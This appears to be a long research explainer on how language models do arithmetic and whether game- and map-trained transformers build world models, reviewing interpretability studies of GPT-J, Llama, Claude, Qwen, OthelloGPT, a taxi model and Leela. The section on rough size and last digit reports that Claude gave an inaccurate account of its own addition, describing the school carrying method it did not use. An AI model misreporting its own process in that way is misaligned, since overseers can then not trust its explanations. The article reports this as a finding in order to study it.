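Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Pythia did far worse in tests by Nikankin and colleagues, who used numbers up to 300 and no instructions in the prompt. Most of Kantamneni and Tegmark's detailed results are for GPT-J, whose MLPs have a simpler design.

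When they ran single numbers through GPT-J, the vectors after the first layer varied with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Among the numbers up to 99, the vectors also had a component that rose roughly in a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which the last digit sets the direction and the size of the number sets the height. In their formula, the vector for $a$ is

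$$h_a=C\,\big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big)^{\top}$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a matrix $C$ fitted to the data. Nine quantities thus stand in for a vector of 4,096 numbers. The choice of periods wasn't entirely neutral. Kantamneni and Tegmark included 100 partly because we count in tens, and the signal at period 2 shows up when they analyse 360 numbers but disappears with 361.

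To test whether the model uses the helix, they replaced the model's real vector for a number with the formula's vector. For example, they could take the prompt "21 + 38 =", replace the vector for 21 with the formula's vector for 47, and measure how far the logit of 85 rises. They compared the effect with that of patching in the model's own vector for 47, and with that of patching in a nine-number summary from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation without assuming any circles.

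| Task | Model's own vector | Helix | PCA summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Whole-number part of a ÷ 5 | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

Each figure is the largest rise in the right answer's logit at any layer. The helix does better than PCA on addition, subtraction and parity but worse on the other three tasks, so GPT-J's representations of numbers have some structure that the helix leaves out. The evidence for the helix is strong on addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result isn't explained by the formula being flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

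According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J then adds in four steps:

1. It represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

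The vectors at the last position support this. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix for a + b restored the right answer better than a 27-dimensional PCA summary. Individual neurons are also consistent with this account. GPT-J gets 80% of the prompts right when all but about 1% of its neurons are held at their average values, and the inputs to that 1% rise and fall with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Up to layer 18 they depend mainly on the two separate numbers, and from layer 19 mainly on the sum.

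The gap is in step 3, where Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric formulas but couldn't isolate that computation. They call the method a Clock based on these layers' inputs and outputs, which a Pizza-like computation could share. The helix for a + b also has less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which they think likely uses a modified algorithm.

A model may add this way, even though it also has a number line, because adding along the line is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number vectors ($R^2=0.997$). For answers up to 100, adding along this line was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. A number line has to be extremely precise to separate 85 from 86, whereas the two are on opposite sides of a circle with period 2.

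GPT-J's mistakes also fit a circular method. When it gave a wrong number, that number was exactly 10 too low 45.7% of the time and exactly 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common on sums that needed a carry, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors of 10 to the last step, where the final logits have a strong period of 10 and so give high scores to numbers 10 away from the answer. A bag of heuristics can make the same mistakes, so these errors don't distinguish the two accounts.

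### Six months after August

Earlier research found that language models also represent months and weekdays in circles, with periods of 12 and 7. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not use the more obvious method of moving six steps around the circle of months.

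The tests covered questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. When the step forward was no longer than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Most errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December.

To locate the calculation, they searched the residual stream for a small set of directions that hold one quantity, such as the starting month. If the directions are right, replacing their contents with those from another prompt should change the answer to match. For example, putting the October from one prompt into "two months after April" should give December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps of the starting point or the step worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swaps of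 the month was about 80 percentage points lower, but swaps of the answer now worked. So this MLP combines the two inputs. A circle of months doesn't appear at the last position until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it in the addition.

Feucht and colleagues then patched between tasks. Copying the answer directions from "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer February, and transfers into month questions worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching. Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14 or 114. Transfers from months to sums gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never produced the name of a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they led to different numbers when patched into sums.

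The method even works on questions the model gets wrong. On month questions, 63% of the transfers showed that the model had computed the right sum (30 for twenty months after October, for example) but then failed to convert it into a month.

This is composition, and it is the clearest evidence so far against a bag of independent rules for addition.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that write mainly to the directions that hold the answer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting every other neuron in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. Most of the sums the model then got wrong had two large numbers, so the selection may be missing some neurons that help with size. Both tests left the other layers intact, so the 28 neurons did not achieve the 86% alone. Months needed 16 neurons,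 weekdays 15 and hours 26, and all but one of these were among the 28.

The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, each with its own period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. As the sum increases, the neurons in a group activate at that period, and they write to directions that represent it. Feucht and colleagues plotted the groups for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for "four hours after 18:00". In each of these, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points towards 22.

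The table works through 18 + 4 on those four circles and a fifth with period 100. The last four columns score some candidate answers by the cosine of their angular distance from 22. Weighting every circle equally is a simplification.

| Period | 18 | 4 | Sum on the circle | Score for 21 | 22 | 32 | 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
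| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 0.95 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | | | | 2.07 | 5 | 2.81 | 4.31 |

The algorithm has no step that carries a 1. On the circle with period 10, adding 8 and 4 goes past the top and ends at 2, and the circles with longer periods determine the tens digit. The closest competing answer to 22 is 42, because only the circle with period 100 separates them. Without the circle with period 20, the closest competing answers would be 12 and 32, which matches GPT-J's tendency to be off by ten.

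The score for 122 would be the same as for 22, since 100 is a multiple of every period in the table. This probably explains the strange 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that dates and times never require a hundreds place, so the transferred sum doesn't specify the hundreds digit.

Period 2 contributes most to separating 22 from its neighbours. Without it, the lead over 21 shrinks from 2.93 to 0.93. Two of the 28 neurons handle parity. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, the other when two even numbers are added, and they push the answer in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two to zero, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

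The neurons may also help explain the part missing from the GPT-J account. In Llama's MLPs, each neuron's activation is the product of two values read from the residual stream. In one neuron with period 5, one value responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the step leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The trigonometric formulas need products like this, with one factor for each number. For dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons have a separate value for each number. But for plain sums, both values in all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, so it isn't clear that the model follows the formulas there.

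Feucht and colleagues also located the periodic directions using only plain sums, then used them to steer the model on the other tasks. For "four months after March", they could set the sum to 6 instead of 7, which should change the answer from July to June. This generally worked, but only at ten times the normal strength, so other parts of the model probably carry some of the same information. They studied a single model and only questions that count forwards, and they do not settle how the model converts 14 to February. It could easily use a list of memorised pairs, which would fit its trouble with sums past the end of the year.

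### Rough size and last digit in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced how the features influenced each other on a single prompt, and checked some of the results by changing features in the original model.

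For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. On one, features for "roughly 36" and "roughly 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, because the other numbers ending in 5 are further from 92. Once the last digit is known, the possible sums are ten apart, so the estimate of size only has to be accurate to within five.

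When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The same features were active as before, so the model described the school method while using another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to add internally without such examples. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence about how it adds in a single forward pass.

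The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where it helped predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1959 + 36 = 1995). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9, but they also feed later features that use the 9 to reach 27. So Claude, like Llama, can use a sum in a later step.

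These examples are selected successes, as Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic also cautions that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation. Editing the two paths changes the model's answers, which is evidence that the model uses them, but it may use others too.

### What wrong answers reveal

A model's errors are useful evidence because studying them doesn't depend on choosing the right neurons or directions. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per token from left to right, so it needs the carry into each column before it has written any of the digits to the right of that column.

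Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digit is then 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

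If the model's estimate of $\Phi$ is slightly noisy, the model should make mistakes mostly when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, and in their best fit the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05. When $\Phi$ is 1.51, the noise would have to be about ten standard deviations to change the carry. When $\Phi$ is 0.98, noise above 0.02 is enough, which happens about a third of the time.

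A school method that failed on long runs of carries would make errors in many of the same places, because a column that adds up to 9 puts $\Phi$ just below a whole number. But the noise model also predicts errors just above whole numbers, for instance when the next column adds up to exactly 10 and so produces a carry whatever the lower digits are. The fitted curve is symmetric around whole numbers and matches the error rates fairly well ($R^2=0.80$), which favours a noisy estimate over the school method.

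The carry also accounts for most of the errors. Wen and colleagues trained probes to read the column sum and the carry from the last layer, then rebuilt the digits from them, getting 86.7% correct. Replacing the probe's carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing its column sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5%. They also steered the last layer's vectors towards those typical of the next digit up, and the output changed with a smaller push in cases near a boundary. This adds little evidence, since pushing towards vectors that produce a 5 should produce a 5 on almost any theory. They did not locate the circuit that does the addition.

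The order in which information appears inside a model gives another reason to doubt that models add by the school method. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) reports that probes trained on Llama-3-8B-Instruct could read the carries in the units, tens and hundreds at about layer 19, together with the whole sum, while the separate digits of the answer only became clear later. Column addition would instead produce the carries one after another, from right to left. Yan did not test which of this information the model uses.

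Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications and did not find the clustering of errors near whole-number carries seen in addition. For Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, the noise model fitted the error rates worse than a flat line. Carries are much larger in multiplication than in addition (the potential reaches 17 in 99 × 99), and several products feed into each column.

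Instead, 92.7% of the 3,542 tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B got wrong had the same parity as the correct digit. Wrong digits chosen at random would match only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the correct parity. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one.

Bolton and colleagues take this as a sign that the model tracks parity more robustly than the exact digit. Another possible explanation is that the model represents the whole product with a component of period 20. This would protect the parity of the tens digit, which is odd exactly when the number's remainder after division by 20 is 10 or more. In the scores for 18 + 4, the strongest alternative to 22 was 42, whose tens digit is wrong but has the right parity. Bolton and colleagues studied only the answers, so they can't show whether either mechanism is at work.

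The pattern is far from universal. The figure was 69.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the more accurate of the two, and 67.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B were at chance, but both multiplied so poorly that bad guesses might have hidden any pattern.

### One set of neurons, two descriptions

The neuron that is active for odd sums is a heuristic when considered alone, because it responds to one pattern and promotes half of the possible answers. But it is also the period-2 component of a sum when considered with the other 27 neurons in layer 18. Both descriptions are correct, so finding such a neuron doesn't show whether the model uses a bag of heuristics or an algorithm.

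Many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found can be translated in the same way. A rule for results ending in 8 corresponds to a peak on the circle with period 10, and a rule for results from 150 to 180 corresponds to a stretch of the number line or of a circle with a long period. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit or the tens digit of a sum, the same kinds of feature that Anthropic had traced in Claude. But a neuron that responds when both numbers are the same doesn't fit this scheme, and neither does one for results divisible by 8, because none of the circles has a period of 8.

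The position of the neurons matters more than their shape. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 is in layer 24 of Llama3-8B. If that model adds and subtracts roughly as Llama-3.1-8B adds, the neuron takes as input a result that layer 18 has already produced. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar pattern in GPT-J, where 84% of the neurons with the largest direct effect on the logits come after layer 18. Much of the bag of heuristics would then turn a finished result into a choice of token, and a more compact mechanism would compute the sum. This is an inference across two versions of Llama and from addition to subtraction, so testing it would require running both analyses on the same model and task.

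The two readings do conflict over what happens outside the sums that researchers have tested, and a few kinds of evidence could separate them.

One is a reusable intermediate result. The transfers by Feucht and colleagues show such a result for small sums in Llama-3.1-8B, and the intermediate sum 9 in "(4 + 5) * 3" is a similar case in Claude. There is no comparable finding for multiplication.

A single formula for addition should work for numbers that were not used to fit it, whereas a collection of rules could have gaps anywhere. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle with period 100 to GPT-J's representations of numbers, leaving out all those ending in 3, and the omitted numbers still fell roughly where expected on the circle. This shows that the representation is regular, but not that the addition is. It is also hard to know which sums were new to GPT-J, because it was trained on a huge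 body of general text.

Observing the combining step would also help, because a complete table of the 100 last-digit sums, such as 6 + 9 ends in 5, would give the same results as the circle with period 10. If neurons multiply a term for one number by a term for the other, as the trigonometric formulas require, the model has a general way to add within the range of its circles. Llama's neurons do this only partly on dates and times, and the mechanism for plain sums remains unclear.

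The most decisive evidence would be whether the number of parts in a model's addition circuit levels off as the numbers get longer. These circuit studies use numbers of at most three digits, and their findings don't simply extend to longer ones. GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, and circles whose periods all divide 100 place 14 and 114 at the same points. Frontier models' scores on long additions don't measure how many parts the models use. Qwen3-4B seems to compute column sums reliably in ten-digit additions, but it estimates the carries.

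Present evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-8B has something close to an algorithm for small sums, which it reuses for dates and times. This algorithm differs from the method taught in school and doesn't extend to numbers of any size. A bag of partial rules is still a reasonable description of multiplication, because the helix explains less of GPT-J's behaviour there, the noisy-carry model fails, and the parity pattern appears in only some models.

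## Models trained on board games and street maps

It is hard to know which sums are new to a model trained on general text. With board games and street maps, researchers can avoid this problem by generating every training example. They can also list every legal move, compute the true state of the board (or the true position of a taxi) after each one, and compare it with the network's internal state. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that chess has another advantage over language, because strong engines can judge any move.

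Most of these experiments test for a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of an environment that the network uses to produce its output. A network can have both a world model and a bag of heuristics. For example, it might compute the state of the board with hundreds of small rules, or choose its moves by applying such rules to an accurate representation of the board.

### Othello

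In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A record of the game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out which discs have flipped.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to continue lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time, and probes could read the contents of each square from its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that very simple probes are enough if they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by color. When researchers edited the board state encoded in the activations, the model's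 predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

OthelloGPT has a world model, but the probes don't show how it computes one. jylin04, Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, traced some of the steps in a version with 8 layers and 25 million parameters. One neuron in layer 1 becomes active when the opponent has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. It then shifts the model's internal representation of the board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. An earlier neuron suppresses it if B4 is empty.

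This rule is often right, because a disc played at the end of an occupied row tends to trap discs in that row. But the move on A4 may have trapped discs in another direction, in which case B4 or C4 may not have flipped. The neuron activates anyway, and the model represents the correct board state only in later layers. The rule also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

Other neurons compute which moves are legal from the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, such as "G1 is empty, the next two squares along are theirs, and the one after is mine". jylin04 and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly across 60,000 positions. Those in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75% of the patterns. Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the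 probabilities of other squares by only 0.03%. Ablating one in the last layer raised the move's probability by about 15%, so those neurons suppress moves. The last layer may be evening out the probabilities, since the training games consisted of random legal moves.

The researchers' best guess was that the model used a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside it. Some readers objected that any fast parallel method would look like a bag of heuristics. A game can last 60 moves and the model has 8 layers, so it can't replay the game one move at a time. Its early layers also can't use the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is only complete in the later layers. One commenter suggested checking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, as a few lines of code can generate the wiring of an adding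 circuit.

The number of legal-move patterns, 1,036, is exactly the number of ways to choose a square, a direction and a number of trapped discs that fit on the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes the rules for flipping discs in a similar form, with a direction and a number of discs to flip before reaching one of the other colour. I would therefore call the legal-move neurons an incomplete copy of one simple rule, repeated for each place on the board. The part that reconstructs the board fits the phrase "bag of heuristics" much better, because it makes wrong guesses and corrects them later.

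### A taxi model and its map of Manhattan

A network can also predict legal moves well without representing much about its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal.

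Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a taxi ride's origin and destination, followed by its moves as compass directions, such as N or SW. They trained a separate transformer on each of three sets of rides. The first set followed shortest paths, the second followed shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and the third took random routes.

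Nearly 100% of the individual moves made by the three models were legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But two places on a map may differ only in what is possible several moves later, so Vafa and colleagues also tested longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, as a model with a coherent map should. The random-walk model scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

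Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by each model's rides, adding a street wherever a ride needed one. The random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct rides, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to Manhattan. The models also handled detours poorly. When the researchers forced the least likely legal move 75% of the time, only 51% of the random-walk model's rides remained valid. The model trained on shortest paths did far worse, completing 8% of its rides when one move in ten was random. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

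In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internals of the random-walk model and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in the residual stream for "the taxi is here". They used these averages to identify the taxi's position on new rides, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also passed each intersection's average through the model's output layer and counted every move with a probability above 1% as legal. This recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections.

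The model uses this map to choose its moves. Beckmann and colleagues tested this with the taxi at an intersection X, one move from its destination. They subtracted the direction for X and added the direction for T, an intersection from which a different move leads to the same destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model then chose the correct move from T, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. The evidence for streets was somewhat weaker than the evidence for intersections. When the researchers inserted an intersection's direction and gave the model a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than any other in 77% of cases.

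The model failed because it stores 4,516 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, which makes their directions overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position is weak and there is enough noise, a different intersection can become the most active, and the model may make a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Most of these errors don't lead to illegal moves, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions. The model can also recover the taxi's position from its recent positions.

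The tests by Vafa and colleagues happened to create the conditions in which the signal is weakest. A typical trip was 32 moves long in the map-drawing test, compared with 9 in training. States in which a taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 left make up only 0.1% of ordinary states. In the map-drawing test, they made up 5.4% of states but produced 57% of the rides that left the map. In the compression test, the model placed both routes at the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including the 94 that failed the test.

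They also tried repairing the model by adding the correct position signal after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move in the map-drawing test rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, successful detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but many failures remain in the detour and compression tests, so a weak position signal in the one layer they corrected may not be the whole cause.

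The result doesn't clear all three models, as this comparison by Beckmann and colleagues shows:

| Training rides | Compression score | Intersections identified reliably | Exact legal moves recovered | Error when steering by compass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 12.7% | 18.1% | 25.8° |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 17.1% | 22.3% | 23.2° |
| Random walks | 0.52 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 18.1° |

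The original verdict still seems about right for the two models trained on shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues had found the same split in Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed. Good players and efficient drivers cover only a small part of the possible games and routes, so a model can imitate them while learning less about the rest.

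Bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a network has no world model, since the network may have an accurate one but fail to locate itself in it. For a related reason, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already excluded from the taxi test any trips that required planning beyond the range of the training rides. Failures on those trips could look like errors in the network's map.

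### Steering without a route

The compass in the last column of the table is a circular representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination, similar to the circles that models use for numbers. When Beckmann and colleagues fixed the compass at a chosen bearing, the random-walk model followed that bearing over the next 12 moves, with a typical error of 18°. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves stayed legal, but success on trips of 18 to 32 moves fell from 94% to 23%.

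The map and the compass both add to the logits of the next move. The signal for the current intersection raises the logits of legal moves, and the compass raises those of moves towards the destination. A second direction in the residual stream controls how much the taxi wanders. Adjusting it cut the average route from 3.7 times the shortest distance to 1.3 times, though slightly fewer rides ended at the destination.

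So this network represents a goal and steers towards it, and there is no sign that it generates and compares several routes. However, Beckmann and colleagues weren't looking specifically for search, and training on random walks does little to encourage it. Neither study explains how the model trained on shortest paths finds the best route almost every time. Its map is poor, and a compass bearing alone isn't enough to identify which streets lead to a dead end.

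### Sudoku

The Othello result changed when researchers looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, and something similar happened with Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on the steps a solver program took on 2.7 million puzzles. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

Probes for the digit in each cell were right only 80% of the time, which suggests that the model represents the grid roughly. But in the middle layers, probes were perfect at detecting whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box, which is the information the rules of Sudoku depend on. To test whether the model uses this information, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited its activations as if the digit it was about to place were already in the cell's row, column and box. This changed the model's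 top choice in 99% of cases.

They also found a small set of neurons in the last MLP that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, and promote that digit. These neurons are clear examples of heuristics, but the residual stream already favours the right digit before they act, so they amplify an answer that earlier layers have largely worked out. The arithmetic neurons that raise the right answer to 226 − 68 may also be amplifying an answer from earlier layers.

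This model does search, in a sense. When simple deductions run out, the solver guesses a digit, follows the consequences, and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. The training examples include these failed branches, so the model learned to write them out too. The search takes place in a chain of thought, so it is not evidence that the model searches within one forward pass.

### Chess from a single evaluation

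Strong chess programs have traditionally searched through huge numbers of possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of this search a network could do without. They had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single engine about 24 years. They trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the labels. The network scores each legal move in a separate forward pass and plays the one with the highest score.

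The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. In fast games on Lichess it reached an Elo rating of 2895 against humans, but 2299 against other programs. Elo measures playing strength, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point in eleven games. Ruoss and colleagues call the 2895 rating grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think that label goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

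Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between their networks and several engines. Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero each combine search with a policy network, which suggests promising moves.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 270M transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
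| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The programs differ in training and in what information they receive about the game, so comparisons between them are rough. But search adds 566 Elo points to Leela and 693 to AlphaZero, and the transformer is rated 412 points below the engine it was trained to imitate.

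The claim that the transformer plays without search also has a small exception. The network judged each position separately and sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. A checkmate in three moves and one in five both count as a 100% chance of winning, so it could switch between plans without completing either. In games against humans and bots, if its top five moves all scored above 99%, the system used Stockfish to confirm this and then played Stockfish's choice among them.

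### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network that chooses moves without explicit search might still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's policy network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, since simple rules are less likely to solve these. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

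If Leela picks the knight move just because it resembles other good sacrifices, h4 shouldn't matter much. To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of the position that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the player's move after next (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right answer by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

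They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the later square back to the square of the first move. Setting a single number in its attention pattern to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Blocking the ones that could reveal what the piece would do after its later move had a large effect in 60% of puzzles. A probe predicted the player's later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

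This is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles. A bag of rules about the current position gives no reason to expect that. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, and search requires comparing several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the seventh move in a sequence, counting both players' moves, and found a weak signal. Cruz also found, across 609 puzzles with two promising lines, that disrupting the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose the other. This is closer to search, since Leela seems to represent more than one option at once. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also report that Leela reasons in parallel.

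However, the head in layer 12 matters much more in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved than in other types of puzzle. A general search procedure should not depend so much on which squares the moves share. Leela may instead have several specialised look-ahead circuits, which would put it between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide Leela's move, even when it works. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In a typical puzzle, the early layers favour captures, later ones favour checks, and the solution appears near the end. But in 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Leela showed much the same signs of look-ahead in these puzzles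 as in the ones it solved, though the signs were somewhat weaker.

In most of these cases, Leela replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety, which is sensible in ordinary games but wrong in puzzles. They adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led Leela to solve 519 it had missed before and fail 129 it had solved. Look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on the final scores, and a simple preference can outweigh it.

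A second output of Leela's network estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. In those puzzles, a search one step deep, comparing the positions after each move, would have been enough to choose correctly between the two.

### Was search avoided, compressed or relearned?

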